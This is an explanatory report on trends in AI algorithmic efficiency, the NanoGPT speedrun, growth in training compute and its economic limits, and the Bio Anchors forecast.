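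The revised paper tests how much the assumption matters by keeping the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed and making the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller. The total gain by 2023 then ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, around a central figure of 3,360-fold. That central figure is about half the 6,930-fold total in the first version. In every case, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for most of the gain.

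The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers but have hardly studied how to scale LSTMs, and better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. But Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers also improve faster with scale than LSTMs in speech recognition, so Transformers probably do scale better.

The 6,930-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues report matches the 2024 study less closely than they suggest. They present it as explaining nearly all of that study's 22,000-fold gain, with a factor of only about 3 left over, but the 22,000-fold figure covers the nine years from 2014 and theirs covers eleven. At a halving time of 8 months, eleven years would give about 93,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 13, or 28 with the revised total. However, the 2024 estimate is very uncertain, and the slow end of its interval, 14.3 months,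 gives only about 600-fold over eleven years. The experiments are therefore compatible with the 2024 study but don't confirm its central estimate.

### Better data

Ho's essay gives a reason to doubt that algorithms alone could have improved tenfold a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate training would have become nearly a million times more efficient. But both are Transformers, and the differences between their designs seem much too small to explain such a gain.

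Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data explains most of the algorithmic progress in language models. The Chinese model Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3's developers used large amounts of synthetic text (written by other models) about mathematics, code and the kinds of question used in benchmarks. Companies also pay experts to write training examples. According to Millidge, two suppliers of such data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

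If this is right, part of the measured gain is specific to the benchmarks. Millidge expects Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, a skill nobody tests. A developer who needs a model for a task unlike the benchmarks would then save less compute than the published rates suggest. Ho's essay accepts the point but allows only a small correction for it, because models trained this way also improve somewhat on other tasks.

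Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one, makes measured efficiency rise even faster. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of the compute. That is a 33-fold gain by the usual measure, which counts the compute used to train the smaller model but not the larger one. Because the larger model has to be trained first, distillation can reduce the compute needed for an existing capability but doesn't explain how developers reach a new one.

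*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its main estimate and still finds that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance falls 6-fold a year, which suggests that distillation doesn't fully explain the fall. This is only moderate evidence, since developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation.

Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see whether design or data makes the bigger difference. Patel and Han (2026) ran this experiment in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published model design and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice.

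| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute saved at 10^19 FLOP | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Newer model design | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both together | About 15× | 1.57× |

The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 dataset, UltraFineWeb, comes from a far larger collection of web pages, which its creators filtered with a program trained to recognise text that improves a model's performance. Measured in doublings, data contributed about two-thirds of the gains and model design one-third.

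Multiplying the separate gains gives a 44-fold reduction in compute, but making both changes at once reduced it only about 15-fold, so multiplying would again have overstated progress. Patel and Han describe the two effects as mostly independent because their sum explains 88% of the differences in test scores. The effects are mostly independent for test scores, but a forecast of training time needs the compute savings, which overlap a lot.

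A gain of 1.57-fold a year means that the compute needed halves about every 18 months. This is close to the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition, but much slower than any estimate for released language models. Patel and Han say they may have underestimated the gain, because their runs were probably too small to benefit from many of the newer designs, some of which exist to keep very large runs from failing. They also left out synthetic data, text written by experts, and everything after pretraining.

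The estimated share due to data could be too high for frontier models. Small models can hold only limited information, so they gain a lot when developers remove useless text, while large models can absorb more of everything. The results also depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on The Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on the much smaller OpenWebText, probably because the tests contained few questions on those subjects. The ranking might have been different with a coding test.

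This experiment can be reconciled with the one by Gundlach and colleagues, which leaves little of the gain for data to explain. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same dataset and measured its loss on that kind of text, so their results could not show the effect of better data. The post *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data and not algorithms* similarly argues that better data is likely to help more with practical tasks than with loss. Patel and Han's comparison also begins after the largest gain in the other study, because their oldest design, GPT-2, was already a Transformer. Both studies find that changes to the Transformer since then have saved fairly little compute in small models.

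Data quality also explains recent progress better than scale does. According to Ho's essay, models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which should not have happened if most gains came from larger runs.

A forecast based on better data assumes that developers will keep finding or making better text, but not that training runs will keep growing, as a forecast based on scale does. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the gains from filtering the same archive again are limited. Once those gains run out, developers would have to rely on synthetic data and paid experts. The published rates of efficiency leave out the compute used to generate synthetic text and the cost of the experts.

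## The NanoGPT speedrun: shorter training on fixed hardware

Released language models differ in hardware, data and training method, so it is hard to say why one was cheaper to train than another. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, avoids most of this problem. Since May 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model to a fixed quality fastest, using the same type of machine and the same text. The record time has fallen from 45 minutes to less than 80 seconds. It halved about every two months at first, but only about every ten months in the year to June 2026.

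### Rules and records

Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, set the task of training a model on eight Nvidia H100s until its loss is at most 3.28 on a fixed sample of about 10 million tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The starting point was a 45-minute run in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to that loss. Models use about 124 million parameters per token. Unlike in MLPerf's closed division, contestants may change the model's design, the optimiser and almost anything else except the stream of text.

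Loss varies from run to run, so contestants must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that their average loss meets the target. The measured time excludes compilation, which translates the training code into GPU instructions. The first compilation takes around seven minutes, several times as long as training now takes.

| Date | Time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's baseline |
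| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon, a new optimiser |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 min | Newer activation function, rescaled attention |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 min | FlexAttention |
| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 min | Several changes to attention and Muon |
| 24 October 2025 | 2.35 min | NorMuon, a variant of Muon |
| 27 May 2026 | 81.2 s | An adjustable gate in the attention layers |
| 11 June 2026 | 77.5 s | Changes found by an AI research system |

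The times up to October 2025 come from the project log in *Modded-NanoGPT*. The 81.2-second time comes from djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, and the company Recursive announced the 77.5-second time. The total speedup is 35-fold.

The log has a few flaws. A change to the timing rules in early 2025 added almost four seconds to the record. Four records from May to July 2025 probably missed the target loss by 0.001, because Jordan had altered a constant when re-timing an earlier record. Jordan let them stand because restoring the constant would probably have fixed them. These flaws have little effect on the long-run trend, but they could matter when comparing consecutive records, some of which are less than a second apart.

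### How Muon works

An optimiser is the rule that turns the corrections from the backward pass into changes to the parameters. Adam, the usual choice, sets the size of each parameter's change separately, while Muon treats each matrix of parameters as a whole.

Muon first averages the recent corrections, which gives a matrix G. Any matrix can be split into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. If a few strong directions dominate G, an ordinary update barely moves the parameters in the others. Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal before it applies the update.

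Calculating the directions exactly would be too slow. Muon instead rescales G and runs it five times through a formula that uses only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very fast. The formula leaves the directions alone and changes each strength s to:

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

Over five rounds, a strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. A strength of 1 ends at 0.70, so two directions that differed tenfold in strength end up almost equal. Jordan found that the strengths don't have to reach exactly 1. Coefficients that leave them between about 0.7 and 1.1 work well and need fewer rounds.

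When Muon was introduced, it cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, a factor of 1.26. That probably understates its value, because contestants improved both Muon and the model around it in the following weeks. flukeskywalker's *modded-nanoGPT-remixed* isolated the optimiser's effect in a tuned baseline and measured 10 minutes 15 seconds with Adam and 6 minutes 7 seconds with Muon, a factor of 1.68.

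### Less computation or better utilisation

The contest fixes the number and type of chips in the time-to-train equation. Contestants can reduce the compute needed, raise utilisation, or switch to a shorter number format.

Karpathy's baseline trained on 10 billion tokens. By early 2025 the record run used 0.73 billion, 13.7 times fewer, and took a fifteenth of the time. Assuming 6 FLOP per parameter per token, hardware utilisation was about 35% in the baseline and 38% in the newer run. This rough calculation ignores part of the work in attention, but it suggests that nearly all of the speedup came from reducing computation. Gundlach's post *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reaches the same conclusion for 2024 to 2026, using AI-assisted estimates of each record's FLOP. In those estimates, everything other than reduced FLOP contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

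Some entries in the log make engineering look more important than that. Dividing Muon's extra arithmetic among the eight GPUs sped up training by a factor of 1.16, a newer version of PyTorch by 1.09, and 16-bit numbers for the network's internal signals by 1.05. These multiply to 1.33, more than Gundlach's total. Other changes probably cancelled some of the gain by lowering utilisation. Muon, for instance, had added work that slowed each step.

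The two kinds of gain are hard to separate, as changes to attention, the part of a Transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones, show. The baseline cut text into pieces of 1,024 tokens and compared every token with all the earlier ones in its piece. In November 2024 a contestant switched to FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that can skip comparisons the model doesn't need, and used it on sequences of about 64,000 tokens, which made training 1.43 times as fast. Five days later another contestant saved a further 7% by starting with a short attention window and widening it during training. Both changes avoid arithmetic, but they were practical only because someone had written fast code for irregular patterns of attention.

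*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by 16 improvements from 2025. By these estimates, ten changes to the model and its training saved 19 seconds, and six engineering changes saved 9 seconds, about a third of the total. A faster attention library saved 3 of those 9 seconds, and fetching the next batch of text while the GPUs were still processing the current one saved 1.5.

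One of the largest recent gains came from a lookup table. ClassicLarry (2026), in *New Record*, gave the model a learned vector for each pair of neighbouring tokens, stored in a table at a position found by hashing the pair. Looking up a vector takes almost no arithmetic, and the CPU can compute the positions while it loads the data. The new record took 1,600 training steps instead of 1,765 and was 5.6 seconds faster, with 5.1 of those seconds due to the lookup table.

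### Would an early extrapolation have held?

The record fell from 45 minutes on 28 May 2024 to 2.93 minutes on 26 January 2025, or 3.9 halvings in eight months. At that pace it would have reached 47 seconds by late May 2025 and 0.6 seconds by June 2026. The actual record in late May 2025 was 2.99 minutes, barely better than January's after adjusting for the new timing rules. The 0.6-second forecast for June 2026 was too low by a factor of more than 100.

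From June 2025 to June 2026, the NanoGPT speedrun's record time fell from 178 seconds to 77.5, a rate of one halving every ten months. This also contradicts an earlier impression, recalled in a comment on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, that the contest had saturated after its first 15-fold gain.

In October 2025, a forecaster could have predicted the June 2026 record quite well by extrapolating from the previous few months. The record had fallen from 2.86 minutes to 2.35 since mid-July, and continuing at that rate gives 90 seconds, 16% above the actual time. A trend starting in January 2025, which includes the months without progress, gives 114 seconds.

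The early pace could not last because contestants were mostly catching up with published research. The baseline dated from 2024 but was close to a 2019 design, so they could start by applying five years of known techniques. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the first 77 records by where their main idea came from. Of the first 20, only Muon was an invention, while the rest imported or adapted known techniques. A third of the later records were inventions. Over the whole period, imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ones 3.0 times and invented ones 1.6 times.

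Gundlach therefore spreads the contest's gains over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets 1.6-fold a year, or a halving every 17 or 18 months. That is close to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for training runs of about this size in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The agreement is partly luck, because for 2019 to 2023 alone the speedrun implies a 6.8-fold gain and the earlier experiments imply only 2.9-fold.

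In July, METR (2026) estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of skilled work, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's reading of the code. The hours needed hardly changed as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. Halving the time takes 69 improvements of 1%, or about 1,100 hours. If that is right, the date of the next halving depends mainly on how many hours people put in, which a trend in training times doesn't measure. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR doubts that the hours per improvement would stay level over a wider range.

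### Do the gains transfer to larger models?

The contest has a second track for a model with 350 million parameters, nearly three times as many as the small track's model. In January 2025 Jordan scaled up the methods from the small track and cut the training time from the baseline's 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, a 12-fold speedup. The small model's speedup was 15-fold at the time, so most of the improvement carried over immediately.

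In an earlier test, in October 2024, Jordan applied that month's methods to a larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. That cut the cost by a factor of 2.5, whereas the small model by then trained more than three times as fast as its baseline. Jordan concedes that some tricks are unlikely to scale, such as softcapping, which limits how extreme the model's output scores can get.

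Karpathy has since carried many speedrun ideas into a separate project, nanochat. Willison (2026) quotes a January 2026 result in which nanochat trained a model slightly better than the largest GPT-2 in 3.04 hours for about $73. Training the original cost about $43,000. The cost fell about 2.5-fold a year, partly because computing became cheaper. Gundlach estimates that hardware gave 11 times as many operations per dollar by 2024, which leaves a fall of about 1.8-fold a year due to everything else. That estimate uses the H100's 8-bit speed. With the 16-bit speed, the remainder is closer to 2-fold a year.

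These models are all tiny by current standards. Muon is the only speedrun invention with a clear record at the frontier, where the developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted it. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, estimated in 2025 that Muon needs about half as much compute as AdamW, a common form of Adam. Wen and colleagues at Stanford University tuned the competing optimisers carefully and found that Muon and its relatives had a smaller advantage, which fell from 1.4-fold at 100 million parameters to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. If that pattern continues, Muon is the opposite of a scale-dependent improvement because its advantage shrinks as models grow, and a forecaster should not apply its speedrun gain to a frontier model.

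MLCommons' AlgoPerf contest guards against this kind of specialisation. It fixes the models as well as the hardware, and tests each training algorithm on eight tasks, from translation to speech recognition, plus variants that contestants don't know in advance. In the first results, from August 2024, the winner used Shampoo, an optimiser closely related to Muon, and trained about 28% faster than a well-tuned form of Adam. For a new optimiser on an unfamiliar model, a gain of about 28% is probably a better guess than the 68% that Muon gave on the speedrun's single task.

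### Records by AI agents

In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested whether AI agents could reproduce 19 of the speedrun's records. Each agent received the previous record's code and, in some versions, hints that ranged from pseudocode to a description written like a research paper. The agents struggled even with detailed hints.

That result is now out of date. METR found four records between September 2025 and early 2026 that are credited in the log jointly to an AI agent and a person. The first, from the company Hiverge, saved about two seconds. Another agent, Station, found that one setting had no effect in the compiled code, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of these ideas as deep, but they looked much like recent human entries.

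METR then ran six models as agents to speed up training further, starting from a March 2026 record and spending up to $10,000 per model on computing and model use. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no gains distinguishable from noise. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which METR equates to one or two human contributions. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One of the rejected changes froze part of the network once the loss came within 0.001 of the target.

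The 77.5-second run was a larger step. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the company's system beat the previous best of 79.7 seconds by 2.8%. The system proposes ideas, tests them and builds on the results. At METR's rate, a person would take about 45 hours to make the same improvement.

Agents have done more on a third track. It fixes the model and counts training steps instead of seconds, so only the optimiser and a few settings can change. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex made about 10,000 runs. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. But the agents relied on ideas that people were publishing at the same time, and when the company required every idea to be new, neither agent could beat the baseline.

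People then lowered the record to 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models without internet access, starting them from a baseline of 3,290 steps. The best, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. GPT-5.5 closed 8%. The stronger models mostly found the same ideas as the weaker ones but tested them more carefully, repeating borderline experiments and removing changes that had stopped helping. None produced a fundamentally new method, so the agents' gains to date resemble those from the contest's first eight months, when most of the speedup came from combining existing techniques.

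## OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute

NanoGPT contestants try to reach a fixed result with less compute, but developers of the largest models have used several times more each year. In 2018 OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. According to Epoch AI, it has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. Over eight years, these two doubling times lead to forecasts that differ by a factor of about 800.

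### Fifteen training runs

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, covers 15 systems, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. The last two are DeepMind programs that learned board games by playing against themselves. Amodei and Hernandez chose well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had published enough detail to estimate that compute.

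Where possible, they counted the operations in each model. Otherwise, they calculated C from the time-to-train equation, usually assuming 33% utilisation. For AlexNet, which trained on two GPUs for five to six days, the two methods gave 4.7 × 10^17 and 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP. (Hernandez and Brown's later figure is lower because they counted a multiplication and an addition as one operation.)

AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. That is 18 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.3 months. The line fitted to all 15 systems gives a doubling time of 3.43 months. OpenAI first rounded this to 3.5, in a version quoted by AI Impacts, and later to 3.4. Amodei and Hernandez aimed to estimate each system's compute to within a factor of two or three. An error of that size in the estimate for AlexNet or AlphaGo Zero would change the doubling time by only about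 a third of a month.

Training compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 11.5-fold a year. OpenAI attributed most of this growth to developers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Until 2014, most runs used between one and eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs, each about five times as fast as the earlier ones.

### How long OpenAI expected the trend to last

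Amodei and Hernandez wrote that past trends could not show how long the growth in training compute would last, and that cost would eventually limit it, but they thought it could continue for several more years. The hardware for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware.

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, was less cautious when he told a committee of the US House of Representatives, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years". Doubling every 3.4 months for five years would increase compute 200,000-fold. But GPT-4, the largest model released by mid-2023, used about 125 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

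Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, objected within weeks that the growth Brockman forecast was unaffordable. Carey started from a cost of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. Compute was growing about tenfold a year, while its price was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. It would pass $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Google or Amazon, after 3.5 to 4.5 years. After five to six years it would reach $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, about the share the Manhattan Project used. Carey's formula has a small error, and correcting it brings these dates forward by three to six months.

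In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise with cloud prices. On the 2018 trend, a single training run would cost $450 million at the end of 2021 and more than US GDP by June 2026. If the compute available per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP by May 2027. The delay is short because the compute needed doubles seven times as often as the compute a dollar buys.

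These calculations correctly showed that the trend could not last, but it did not end for lack of money. GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, cost around $4.6 million, less than half of Carey's estimate for AlphaGo Zero. An analysis by Lyzhov, cited by Sevilla and colleagues, found that GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Growth in the record had therefore nearly stopped at a cost that large companies could easily afford. In November 2019, when the record had barely risen for two years, OpenAI still wrote that it was hard to be confident the trend would stop.

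Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, argued that if compute had grown faster than people thought, each unit had produced less progress than they thought, and growth would reach its limits sooner. This was a reasonable argument against treating the 3.4-month figure as a sign that very capable AI was near.

### Later measurements

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems, about eight times as many as OpenAI. Excluding a group of unusually large models, they found that training compute had doubled every 5.7 months since 2010, with a 95% interval of roughly four to nine months. The large models formed a separate trend from late 2015, in which compute doubled about every ten months. The table extends each rate for eight years, roughly the time since OpenAI published its analysis.

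| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 316 million-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, most models, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 120,000-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest models, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 830-fold |
| Epoch AI, frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 390,000-fold |
| Moore's law | 24 months | 16-fold |

Training compute doubles 28.2 times in eight years under OpenAI's trend and 18.6 times under Epoch AI's fivefold yearly growth. The difference of 9.7 doublings is a factor of about 800 in compute.

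Even that comparison makes the 2018 trend look more accurate than it was, because Epoch AI's figure starts in 2020 and leaves out the years when the record for training compute hardly rose. Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, used only about 3,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Extending the 2018 trend eight years from AlphaGo Zero gives a run of 5 × 10^31 FLOP, which is too high by a factor of about 100,000. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would take about 200 years to complete such a run.

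The slower rate fits later models better. Epoch AI checked in 2024 what growth of fourfold a year from GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would have predicted. It gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out with an estimated 2 × 10^25, and 4 × 10^25 for December 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra came out with an estimated 5 × 10^25. The fourfold rate comes partly from data after 2020, so this is not a true hindcast. Using only earlier data, Epoch AI finds growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for the ten largest at any time. Those rates would have put GPT-4 between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a wide range that includes the estimate. OpenAI's rate, even restarted from GPT-3, gives 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4, about 14 times the estimate.

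### How a few runs set the slope

All three of the 2017 systems in OpenAI's data play games. Epoch AI notes that AlphaGo Zero, the most extreme of the three, used most of its compute to simulate games for training data, which makes it a poor guide to other kinds of AI. According to Lohn and Musser, the 2018 trend line predicted about five times as much compute as GPT-3 used. Extending the same line back to October 2017 gives about one-fiftieth of the compute that AlphaGo Zero used.

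Two of the largest runs from 2016 are also unusual. One is an architecture search, for which OpenAI added up the compute used to train 12,800 small networks. The other is Google's translation system, for which OpenAI estimated the compute for the research version and multiplied it by about 32 because the production version used far more data.

Without these five runs, the largest one left is Xception, an image-recognition network from October 2016 that used about 900 times as much compute as AlexNet. This implies a doubling every 5.0 months, close to the rate since 2020. A comparison of two models is crude, but Sevilla and colleagues' larger dataset supports the same explanation:

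| Models | Doubling time, 2012–2017 | Doubling time, 2017–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 months | 4.5 months |
| Without the largest | 4.5 months | 4.2 months |
| Only the largest | 3.0 months (from 2015) | 8.7 months |

Their doubling time for all models in OpenAI's period, 3.7 months, is close to OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI had measured those years correctly. But the fast growth depended partly on seven very large models, including several versions of AlphaGo, and training compute for that group then grew much more slowly. Compute for most other models grew at about the same pace throughout.

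The same outliers later made growth look slower than it was. A forecaster who started from AlphaGo Zero in 2017 and ended with GPT-3 in 2020 would have concluded that growth had almost stopped. Epoch AI finds that frontier compute grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018 if the two largest AlphaGo runs are excluded. Including them lowers the estimate to 3.3-fold.

### More chips, longer runs and better chips

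Even without the outliers, growth at the frontier slowed around 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that this happened because early experiments were small compared with the hardware developers already had. A laboratory could go from two GPUs to a hundred without building anything new, but runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed a large dedicated cluster. Sevilla and colleagues also suggest that the chip shortage of 2020–22, limited budgets and the difficulty of splitting a model across thousands of chips may have held back the largest runs.

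Growth stayed far above Moore's law because developers kept buying more chips and using them for longer. Epoch AI splits the increase since 2018 into three parts:

| Source | Growth per year | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 41% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |

The shares are measured on a logarithmic scale. Faster chips alone would have doubled training compute every two years, the pace of Moore's law, and the rest of the growth came from more chips and longer runs. Better utilisation may have contributed another factor of 1.1 a year, but Epoch AI has utilisation figures for only 22 models.

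A separate study of 500 AI supercomputers gives similar results. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports that the number of chips in these systems and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. Combined with the growth in training time, that would raise compute about 3.9-fold a year.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year, or tenfold every 22 months. This is slower than the tenfold rise every 13 to 17 months in Carey's calculation, but it still cannot continue for long. If compute grows fivefold a year, each dollar buys about 1.43 times as much compute as the year before, close to the measured improvement in chip price-performance.

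### Why the largest runs do not get shorter

In the time-to-train equation, more and faster chips reduce training time T only if training compute C grows more slowly than the chips' total speed. Since 2018, the number of chips and their speed have together grown about 2.4-fold a year. A model of fixed size could therefore train about 76 times as fast after five years, even without better algorithms. But developers increased training compute by more than 2.4-fold a year, so their runs got longer. If run length grows 1.53-fold a year, a frontier run takes 8.4 times as long after five years. Forecasting whether faster hardware will shorten frontier training therefore also requires forecasting how much larger developers will make their models.

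Epoch AI puts the economic limit on training runs at about nine months, so developers cannot keep gaining compute by training for longer. Run length has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If it stopped growing at nine months and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. To keep up the fivefold pace, developers would have to add chips even faster.

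### Money, power and construction time

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Leading laboratories can increase their compute faster than the supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share started at 20% and their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, they would use about 80% within five years.

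After that, laboratories could keep increasing their compute fourfold a year only if the whole industry's compute grew as fast. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of US GDP. If chips' performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49-fold a year, fourfold growth in compute requires spending to grow 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $7 trillion in 2029, more than a fifth of today's US GDP. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

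Compute spending at the leading laboratories is still rising very fast. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Power is a less immediate limit for the United States as a whole. The capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* forecasts that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and 30 gigawatts is about 5% of the country's average generating capacity. Delivering a gigawatt to a single site is harder.

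A gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. Among the sites Epoch AI has tracked, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranges from 1 to 3.6 years. At fivefold growth a year, training compute rises about 29-fold in 2.1 years, so a company has to commit to a site long before it knows whether a run that large will be worth the money.

These long lead times also help forecasters, because Epoch AI can follow construction through satellite images and building permits. The largest planned site it reports is Meta's Hyperion, which should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, released in July 2025, a run on the trend would use about 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP by that date. At the H100's 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation, Hyperion would need a little over seven months to complete that run, so it could not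 finish before August 2028. To stay on the trend, a developer would have to train in a number format with fewer bits, link several sites or open a larger site sooner.

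## The Bio Anchors forecast: hardware, algorithms and spending combined

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates when developers will be able to afford to train an AI system that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecast, known as Bio Anchors, multiplies trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms, and its median date is about 2050. Its estimate of the size of the largest training run in 2025 was nearly right. By most later measurements, it greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, which was enough to make its median date more than ten years later.

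### Three trends and six anchors

Cotra asked two separate questions: how much compute the target system, "transformative AI", would need with the algorithms of 2020, and when a developer could afford that much. The second question depends on effective compute, which is the compute that 2020 methods would need to match a given training run:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency relative to 2020

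For example, a run of 10^26 FLOP with methods twice as efficient as those of 2020 counts as 2 × 10^26.

She expected the most expensive run to cost $1 billion by 2025, which required spending to double about every six months. That is somewhat faster than the threefold yearly growth that Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found for the years up to mid-2022. After 2025, she expected spending to double only every two years. She based this on a guess that a company could spend about $100 billion on a single run by 2040, since Microsoft and Alphabet each already held more than $100 billion in cash and could borrow more. She capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a limit suggested by the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

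Bio Anchors forecast that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years. Progress had recently been slower, but it had been faster for a much longer period before that. Cotra considered this the forecast that an expert could most easily correct, because she had not interviewed hardware specialists or read the industry's technical roadmaps.

To estimate the compute requirement, Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and derived six estimates from it. The lifetime anchor counts the arithmetic a brain does from birth to age 32, and the evolution anchor counts the arithmetic of all nervous systems since the first neurons. The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The other three assume a neural network with roughly the brain's processing power and differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether a change improved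 the network.

The weights in the table come from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*. The last two columns give Cotra's assumptions about how fast and how far better algorithms would reduce each requirement.

| Anchor | Weight | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Halving time | Largest total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100× |
| Neural network, short horizon | 15% | 10^31 | 3 years | 100× |
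| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000× |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000× |
| Neural network, long horizon | 20% | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000× |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000× |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are much too low.

### Why Cotra chose a slower rate for algorithms

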